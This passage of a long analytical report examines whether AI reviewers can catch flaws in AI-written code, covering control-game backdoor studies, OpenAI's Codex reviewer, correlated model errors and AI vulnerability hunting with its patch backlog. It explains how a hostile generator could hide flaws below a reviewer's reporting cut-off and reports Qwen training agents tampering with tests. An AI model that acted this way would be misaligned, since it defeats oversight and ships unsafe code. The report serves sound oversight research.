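No one seems to have replicated the full game with newer models. The closest study, *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026), found that an AI reviewer caught 77% of older models' backdoors but only 37% of those written by the newer Claude Sonnet 5. When invalid backdoors were excluded, the rates were 78% and 61%, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. That second comparison covered only 54 programs, so it is at most weak evidence that models have begun to write subtler backdoors.

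### Honest mistakes also get harder to catch

More evidence comes from experiments in which one model checks another's ordinary answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge samples of one another's answers. To compare generators fairly, they measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. This avoids the mixing of models and problems that weakens Backdoor Code's result on subtlety.

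Wrong answers from stronger generators were much harder to catch. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The Qwen models come from the same developer, so similarities between them may explain part of that drop, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while strong models more often made one early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, so the answer looked sound.

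The verifiers' recall fell even though no model in this study was trying to deceive anyone. A planted flaw can look like a mistake, so reviewers who miss a strong model's unintentional errors would probably also miss many of the flaws it plants.

Using a stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematical problems, verification accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o was only slightly more useful than a much smaller model for filtering a strong generator's answers. A laboratory that responds to a better generator by using a somewhat better reviewer may therefore gain little on the cases it worries about most.

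The same thing happens with code. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that verifiers wrongly accepted a larger share of bad solutions to three sets of programming problems as the generators became more capable. For verifiers that score each solution and accept everything above a cut-off, Iyengar attributes the rise to how the cut-off was calibrated. This diagnosis is more hopeful because people can make the cut-off stricter, though they would then reject more correct solutions.

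*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test of deliberate deception, though without code review. It used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, both as agents and as judges of whether an agent had faked its results. Each judge assessed 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each size of agent. The accuracy of ordinary AI judges fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest.

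Judges that used formal checks stayed between 91% and 96% accurate. In this method, the AI judge answers only narrow factual questions about what the agent did, and a logic program works out whether the answers satisfy the rules. If a traveller asks for a hotel from the day a flight lands, the judge extracts the two dates and the program compares them. A persuasive explanation from the agent has much less effect on a comparison of dates. The judge can still extract a fact wrongly or overlook a rule. The correct labels also came from a vote among three stronger AI models, so accuracy here means agreement with that vote.

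### When a weaker reviewer is good enough

A wider capability gap does not always make checking harder. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests how well one model's response to another's answer reveals errors, at different capability gaps between the two. The gap made no significant difference on the general-knowledge test MMLU or on school mathematics problems. On TriviaQA, verifiers did better the larger their capability lead over the answering model, with a correlation of 0.63. A verifier probably needs to know the fact to catch a wrong answer to a trivia question.

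Weaker models also did fairly well at checking proofs. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested two leading models and four smaller ones on competition proofs that human experts had graded. On balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, the best large model scored 87.7% and the weakest small one 76.6%. The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which is the worse kind of error for security. They did this about 13 percentage points more often than the large models.

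Better instructions closed much of the gap. The researchers called the same small model 12 times per proof, seven times with specialised instructions such as checking each step or looking for misused theorems. They accepted a proof only if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised a small model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. An earlier set of 12 prompts, designed only to find errors, had together caught 137 of 140 flawed proofs, but some of the prompts rejected more than a third of the correct proofs.

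So a reviewer's failure to find a flaw may mean only that nobody asked it the right question. The guards in Backdoor Code might have done better with varied instructions. But proofs suit this approach unusually well, because the whole argument is on the page. The study also did not vary the generator's strength, so we can't tell whether the improvement would hold against a much stronger one.

A reviewer's results on one set of problems can also be misleading about how it will do on harder ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which took more than 500 hours of human work to build, tests how well reviewers find errors in leading models' answers to recent, difficult mathematics problems. One specialised verifier scored 78.3 on an older test but 37.3 on this one.

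### Whether to choose a reviewer from another family

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking worked better across model families than within one. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or another model in their family. With answers from other families, this tendency disappeared and even reversed slightly. This supports giving Claude's code to a reviewer other than Claude, and the advantage of doing so may grow as models improve.

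Choosing a second reviewer from another model family may help only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge the same fixed statements and measured how often two of them accepted the same false one. Up to 37% of the statements that both models in a pair accepted were false. The researchers also read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

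The arithmetic explains why. If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of flaws and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of flaws. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same flaw only 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, this rises to 4.2%, and with a correlation of 0.26, to 3.3%. Halving each reviewer's miss rate to 5% lowers it to 2.0%, even at the higher correlation. A laboratory choosing a second reviewer should therefore usually care more about its miss rate than about who made it.

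However, good reviewers may be getting more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. If that continues, each additional reviewer will catch fewer of the flaws that the others miss. Similarly, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

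## OpenAI's automated code reviewer

Programmers will ignore a reviewer that keeps wasting their time with false alarms. A guard in the Backdoor Code game didn't face this constraint, because it could flag every program without penalty. OpenAI has described in some detail how it handles false alarms, first with a research model in 2024 and then with the reviewer its engineers now use. Nearly all of OpenAI's evidence concerns accidental bugs.

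### CriticGPT, the forerunner

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to read a program and list its errors. To get programs with known errors, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also ranked critiques of the altered code, and the training rewarded the kind they ranked highly.

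The researchers then compared people alone, CriticGPT alone and the two together. The people were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, who could run the code and look things up. They took a median of about 50 minutes per program, but CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. But the model also reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did.

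In the teams, a contractor edited CriticGPT's list of comments. The teams were about as thorough as the model alone and much more thorough than people alone, and their rate of false alarms fell between the two. So the contractors improved the review's precision but barely improved its recall. They often kept the model's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. That is discouraging for anyone who expects a human reviewer to find what the AI reviewer missed, although the contractors might have added more if they had read the code before seeing the list.

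McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in specialist knowledge. They expect some people could have beaten the model. The programs were short, and there were no other files to consult.

### How the current reviewer works

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. Most earlier AI reviewers received only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is fast, but it misses bugs that depend on how the rest of the program uses those lines.

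OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole repository and run code, so it can test a suspected bug before reporting it. For example, if a changed function might crash when it receives an empty list, the reviewer can find every place that calls the function, check whether any of them could pass an empty list, and run that case. If the program doesn't crash, the reviewer can drop the issue without reporting it.

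When the researchers gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, though improving one usually worsens the other. Training it specifically for review helped further. Experienced engineers rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and the trained reviewer made fewer wrong or unimportant comments than GPT-5 did when given only the changed lines.

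OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool. For the automatic checks it uses while training models to write code, it instead tries to catch as many errors as possible, because false alarms during training don't waste anyone's time.

False alarms seem to be a large problem for current models. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more detailed instructions can lead a model to report errors that do not exist, so they are not a reliable solution.

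### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make the comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later repairs, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is

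60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*) = 70*p* − 15

This is positive when *p* is above 15/70, or about 21%. A comment can therefore be worth making even if it has a nearly 80% chance of being wrong.

The break-even point depends on how bad the bug would be. If fixing a misspelt note would save only 5 minutes, a comment about it never saves time overall, because even a comment certain to be correct only makes up for the time spent checking it. If the bug is a vulnerability that would cost 100 hours, the break-even point drops to about 0.25%, or one correct comment in 400. The formula therefore favours a very noisy reviewer for serious security flaws.

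In practice, the time needed to check a comment varies. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described several comments that looked wrong until an hour's investigation showed they were right. If checking takes 60 minutes instead of 5, a comment that saves 60 minutes can at best break even. Each false alarm also makes programmers more likely to dismiss the next warning, an effect that would be hard to measure.

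### The figures from daily use

As of October 2025, the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. If a person spent 50 minutes on each, as the CriticGPT contractors did on their short programs, the work would take about 83,000 hours a day, which would require more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. Without AI review, much of this code would probably get only a quick glance from a person.

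The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive, and OpenAI saw fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix.

This is good evidence that programmers find the tool useful, but it doesn't measure precision, because an author may make a needless change to satisfy the reviewer or put off dealing with a correct comment. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on AI-written code, or that people put less effort into code they did not write.

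The figures are even less informative about recall, because a missed flaw produces no comment. The reviewer would comment on fewer of Codex's changes if Codex began to write better code, but also if it got better at writing flaws that the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. They rely on comparing the reviewer's results on AI-written and human-written code, and so far they consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

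### Why checking can cost less than writing

Writing a correct program requires getting everything right, which often means searching through many possible designs. A reviewer only has to find one error, and can look for it by making a few well-chosen guesses about where the program might fail and testing them. For example, if a sorting function loses repeated entries, one list with a repeated number will expose the bug, however long the function took to write.

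Trębacz and colleagues tested this by varying how much computation the reviewer could use. They used bugs in OpenAI's code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer still found a large share of the serious bugs when it used only a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms.

But when they cut the reviewer's budget, its recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. They suggest that AI-written code may be harder to check, but their experiment doesn't establish why. One plausible reason is that Codex had already reasoned about its own code and removed the mistakes that were easy to find. The remaining mistakes would take more reasoning to find, much as strong models' wrong answers were harder to catch in the experiments by Zhou, Xu and colleagues. If so,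 the gap between the effort needed to write code and the effort needed to check it may shrink as generators improve. Another possibility is that Codex has trouble detecting the kinds of mistakes it makes.

The test set contained only bugs that somebody had already found. It therefore left out those that both the earlier reviewer and the human authors missed, which would be the most useful for a hostile generator to plant.

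Showing that a program is correct is harder than showing that it has a bug, because tests cover so few of the possible inputs. Without a formal proof, a reviewer that approves a change is judging that it has searched hard enough for bugs.

### Flaws that fall below the cut-off

With a cut-off of 21%, the reviewer does not report a line that it rates 15% likely to be a bug. This is sensible when the author is merely careless, because accidental bugs vary in how suspicious they look and the reviewer misses only the least suspicious ones. If those make up 15% of all accidental bugs, the reviewer reports the other 85%.

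A hostile author could choose all its flaws from the innocent-looking 15%, and the reviewer would miss nearly every one. Even a visible flaw can get through if it looks too unlikely to be worth five minutes of someone's time.

Lowering the cut-off would help, and it is the right response under OpenAI's formula when a flaw could be a backdoor. OpenAI lets projects adjust the reviewer's instructions, so a team could have it flag fewer problems in a research notebook and more in login code. However, hostile changes are presumably very rare, so nearly all the extra warnings would be false.

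The reviewer might work better if it investigated its low-confidence findings for longer before deciding whether to report them. The budget experiment somewhat supports this, because extra computation mainly removed false alarms, and computation costs less than a programmer's time. OpenAI has not said how well this approach would work against planted flaws.

In OpenAI's results, the closest thing to planted flaws is the set of bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. CriticGPT still did better than human reviewers on such bugs. But people inserted these bugs, and the programs were short, so we can learn little from them about what a superintelligent generator could hide in a large program.

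### When the writer and the reviewer are the same model

Codex reviews the code it writes, using the same underlying model for both tasks. This removes the capability gap between generator and reviewer, but the reviewer may share the generator's blind spots and any hostility it has.

Engineers have tried to solve a similar problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. The method's expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If they do, and three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

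In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran each one on a million random inputs.

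Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program.

The researchers had told the students not to discuss the project, and programs from both universities had the same faults. Many of the students had made mistakes in the same parts of the geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only for 0. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent such shared faults.

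*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Using different agents did not solve the problem. Of the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to confuse the smallest circle that encloses three points with the circle that passes through all of them.

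Taking a majority vote among three programs still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million inputs to 131, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. That is also the number of inputs on which programs in each of the three languages failed together, which suggests that voting removed the mistakes that only one program made and left the ones that most of the failing programs shared.

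Both experiments concern writing code, but the lesson probably applies to review too. A reviewer that has the geometry wrong will approve code with the same mistake.

### How similar the models' errors are

Models' errors also coincide in other kinds of work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that errors became more similar as accuracy rose, and that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for those models' accuracy. This is a concern for a laboratory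 that uses the same model to generate and review code.

A large panel of reviewers may therefore be worth much less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel. These were language tasks, and the correlation could be lower for bugs that a reviewer can confirm by running the program.

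Average correlations can also hide the cases that matter most, in which every reviewer misses the same flaw. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 flaws out of 100, and every pair of reviewers has exactly one missed flaw in common. If it is the same flaw for every pair, it gets past all three reviewers, but if it is a different flaw for each pair, none does, even though the pairwise figures are identical. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured how often every model in a pool fails on the same question. The study covered 67 models in all. On 7.9% of programming tasks, every model in the pool failed, so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those tasks right.

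Direct tests of same-model review give a more mixed picture. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 competition problems and then review and rewrite them without running any code. The results depended on who wrote the draft:

| Writer | Correct without review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
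|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed programs and broke six that had worked, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes on a second reading. Claude had only ten failed programs. When it reviewed its own code, it fixed three of them and broke three working programs, while GPT-5.5, reviewing the same code, fixed three and broke 13. Review by another company's model did harm here because GPT-5.5 was the weaker programmer and "corrected" code that was already right.

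Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found some benefit from mixing models in a small experiment with 150 errors planted in code and documents that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

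OpenAI's arrangement is defensible for accidental bugs, because a model reviewing its own work catches many of them and a weaker outside reviewer might catch fewer. The arrangement is much harder to defend if the generator is hostile, because it would be unusually good at predicting what a copy of itself tends to miss.

### When people trust the reviewer too much

OpenAI still expects people to exercise judgement, and Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on the reviewer a serious risk. In the talk, Trębacz said that people had already begun to rely on it to verify code and might take its approval to mean that code was safe to deploy. OpenAI watches for over-reliance by tracking the bugs that get past review, and at the time the problem was not prominent. Tracking bugs this way would not reveal a backdoor that nobody had used yet.

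A reviewer tuned for few false alarms makes this problem worse, because when it reports nothing, it may have found nothing or it may have detected a possible flaw that fell below the cut-off. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents should replace human inspection, concedes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while an AI may silently approve the code. It recommends training AI reviewers to say when they do not know.

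According to *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), people who review AI-written changes spread their effort without regard to risk and accept changes without seeing the model's reasoning.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person working alone catches half of all flaws, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of accidental flaws but only 20% of planted ones. If the person stays alert and catches half of what the AI misses, together they catch 90% of accidental flaws and 60% of planted ones. Now suppose the person comes to trust the AI and catches only a tenth of what it misses. They still catch 82% of accidental flaws, so the team's experience seems to justify its trust. But they catch only 28% of planted flaws, down from the 50% the person caught alone.

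### Training a generator against its checks

A generator may also learn to get past a check without anyone intending it to. While a company trains a coding model, automatic checks decide which attempts earn a reward, and the training reinforces whatever passes, including tricks.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, observed this while training Alibaba's Qwen models on tasks taken from real pull requests and checked with the projects' tests. Some agents tampered with the tests, and others looked for the original programmer's solution. Tampering didn't help on average, but runs where the agent found the solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs, so training would have tended to encourage looking for it.

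The team then added an AI judge to screen out badly specified tasks and a monitor that checked the agents' actions as well as their submissions. Across three sets of test problems, the resulting model solved 0.56% by cheating, down from 28.57%, and 60.53% honestly, up from 40.22%.

Even so, the Qwen Team argues that the old rule that checking is easier than writing no longer holds for coding agents, and that no fixed check will stay effective as they improve. The team reasons that a check only approximates what people want. A good check has to be easy to run at scale, faithful to people's intentions and hard to game, but most methods meet only two of these requirements. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover little of what people care about. AI judges are also easy to run at scale and cover more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts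 are faithful and hard to game, but there are not enough of them.

The Qwen Team is concerned with whether a program does everything its user wanted, so its position is compatible with OpenAI's finding that a reviewer can find known bugs with little compute. OpenAI keeps the checks it uses in training separate from the reviewer it deploys. This should give the generator fewer chances to learn the deployed reviewer's weaknesses, though the protection is incomplete when the generator and reviewer are the same model.

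The Qwen Team's remedy is to keep improving the checks alongside the generator, which worked in its experiments. This is easier in training than in a finished product, because a company that discovers a cheating model can retrain an earlier copy but cannot so easily take back code that its customers are already running.

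## AI bug-hunting in open-source software and the backlog of fixes

Code that has passed review still contains flaws, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. In this work, defenders use the strongest models to search programs that people already use, and maintainers fix the flaws found. So far the models have found flaws much faster than people have fixed them.

### How a model finds and reports a flaw

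Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unavailable to the public, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

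Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes such a search of the Firefox browser's code in detail. Mozilla tells an AI agent that there is a bug in a particular file and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The agent might guess, for example, that a certain sequence of events makes the browser use memory it has already released. It then writes an input that should cause this and runs it in a copy of Firefox that reports memory errors. If an error appears, Mozilla's engineers can reproduce the bug. If not, the agent can revise or drop its guess.

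Mozilla had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for flaws by only reading the code, but the models raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. The test cases largely solved that problem, much as running code helped OpenAI's reviewer.

For open-source projects, Anthropic usually also has human reviewers at one of six outside security firms reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, which goes privately to the maintainers. By convention, the details stay private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if the maintainers release one early.

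The maintainer then has to understand the flaw, decide whether an attacker could reach it, choose a fix that suits the rest of the program, check that the fix breaks nothing else, and release a new version, which users still have to install.

In October, Anthropic launched the OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that ask to join. It sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). The security company VulnCheck objects that this leaves validation to the maintainers. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticizes the whole programme.

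### Firefox, radare2 and curl

Firefox 150, released on 21 April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them, although an attacker would usually need to combine several flaws to take over a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 had found only 22 of the vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 148. Some of the bugs Mythos Preview found were 15 or 20 years old and had gone undetected despite years of automated testing and expert attention.

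Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, which is more than most open-source projects could find, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla says the work took long days over several months.

Radare2, a set of tools for analysing compiled programs, has over a million lines of code and one maintainer, who works on it as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land*, the maintainer, pancake (2026), describes receiving 372 reports from the OSS Scanner in a single email. Each report included a way to reproduce the flaw, and he spotted no false positives. The project's policy was to fix and disclose any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

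His employer gave him a couple of weeks to work on the reports, and he fixed about 200 in four days with the help of several AI models. The patches that came with the reports often needed reworking. Some treated a symptom rather than its cause, some ignored relevant design decisions, and some left similar bugs in nearby code. Following up one report could uncover another four bugs, and the 372 reports grew to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign.

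Most of the reports on curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, described real bugs, but few described vulnerabilities. On 9 November, VulnCheck wrote that curl had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post on the blog of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, gives a fuller tally of 45 reports. Five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was wrong.

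The scanner's precision on curl was 5/45, or 11%, if only vulnerabilities count, and 41/45, or 91%, if any real bug counts. Most of the 19 rejected reports described real bugs but were wrong about what an attacker could do with them. These reports still take up maintainers' time, because maintainers have to look at anything labelled as a security flaw immediately.

The difference between radare2 and curl is probably due partly to how thoroughly people had already searched each one for bugs. An earlier Mythos scan of curl yielded a single low-severity vulnerability, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. But curl is among the most thoroughly tested programs of its kind, so this result is a poor guide to what a scan would find in other programs.

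Published vulnerabilities have risen sharply across the software industry. The research group Epoch AI counts CVE records, the entries in a public catalogue of known flaws. Its *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 7,995 high-severity and critical records for November 2026, against an average of about 1,630 a month in 2025. To reduce noise from less reliable reporters, Epoch AI also looked at 21 large vendors and open-source organisations. Their total for June was more than 3.5 times that of the highest month before the Mythos announcement. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* puts the June total at about 1,500. Some of the increase may come from growing interest in bug-hunting. The counts also cover only flaws that people found and published, so they can rise while software is getting safer.

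### How many of the flaws have been fixed

Of the 37,966 findings that Anthropic reported by 2 November 2026, VulnCheck counts 7,349 as made public and 217 as marked fixed. It adds that Anthropic's total rose by nearly 12,000 after early September, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

Anthropic's records support the general complaint but not the way VulnCheck presents it. For the same date, Anthropic (2026) lists the same 37,966 findings as candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities before anyone has checked them. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Maintainers cannot fix flaws they don't know about, and they had received reports of only 5,087.

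The 7,349 figure counts entries in Anthropic's public ledger, not published flaws, and most of the entries reveal almost nothing. Each entry is a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of a finding. The hash lets Anthropic prove later what it had found without telling attackers where to look. Anthropic names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends.

Anthropic counts 629 fixes, nearly three times VulnCheck's 217. The most likely explanation is that VulnCheck counted the entries that publicly show a fix, while Anthropic also counts fixes for flaws whose details are still secret. A similar gap existed in June, when VulnCheck found 27 entries marked fixed although Anthropic had announced 88 security advisories. VulnCheck had reason to doubt that 217 was complete, because its own search of public records found 442 CVEs that it could credit to Anthropic.

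The "marked fixed" count also leaves out other repairs. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to look for the fix itself. The dashboard covers Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, so it also misses most of what Glasswing's partners repaired in their own software. But even Anthropic's figure of 629 overstates safety in one respect, because it counts every fix a project has released, whether or not users have installed it.

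VulnCheck also counted more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger and took them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's definitions suggest otherwise, because Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it describes the same bug as another Anthropic finding, and as withdrawn when it repeats an already known issue.

Even by Anthropic's figures, fixes lag far behind discoveries. The table compares these figures with the totals for May, which Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

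| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. At three patches a day, clearing the backlog would take about four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The backlog may include flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix, as well as false positives, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check.

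Reviewing and reporting bugs has its own backlog. More than 31,000 candidates have had no outside review, and Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed bugs to maintainers because it lacks the capacity. Outsiders can check little of this. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a June post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust data it would not release.

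### Why repairs are slow and sometimes do harm

High- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The difficulty is only partly technical. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code, where they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a stranger's report. The radare2 project made 200 fixes in four days, nearly as many as VulnCheck found marked fixed in Anthropic's ledger after seven months. This also suggests that a maintainer with time and good AI tools can work very quickly.

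But patching quickly is risky, because a patch changes a working system. In November 2026, the US National Security Agency's internal classified network was disrupted for three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that agency staff had been patching PHP, a common programming language, and that some systems had not come back up as expected (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). The agency closed its headquarters to most employees one evening and staggered their arrival the next day, though a source said that classified work continued.

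Officials ruled out a cyberattack. In an earlier report, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, Matishak said it was unknown whether an AI or a person had found the PHP vulnerability. The outage is therefore good evidence that patching can be disruptive, but only suggestive evidence about AI bug-hunting.

The pressure to patch has grown. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Experts told the newspaper that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that rushing to fix flaws found by AI can cause new glitches.

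An organisation that tests each patch for a month avoids some outages, but during that month it remains exposed to a flaw that attackers may already know about. They may even have learned of it from the patch, because a fix for an open-source program is public and shows which lines were wrong. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can work out what the flaw was, then look for computers still running the old one. Before AI, this took skill and often days of work. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost of turning a flaw into an attack, which makes every delay in installing updates more dangerous.

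Maintainers therefore try to keep details private for a while. Mozilla normally hides its bug reports for several months after shipping a fix, though it published a few early in this case to persuade other projects to act. Secrecy helps less when the corrected code is public, and according to daniel.haxx.se, researchers already use AI to search published fixes. Since 26 October, curl has handled minor flaws in public from the start, which saves its overloaded maintainers some work.

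### Whether the flaws can run out

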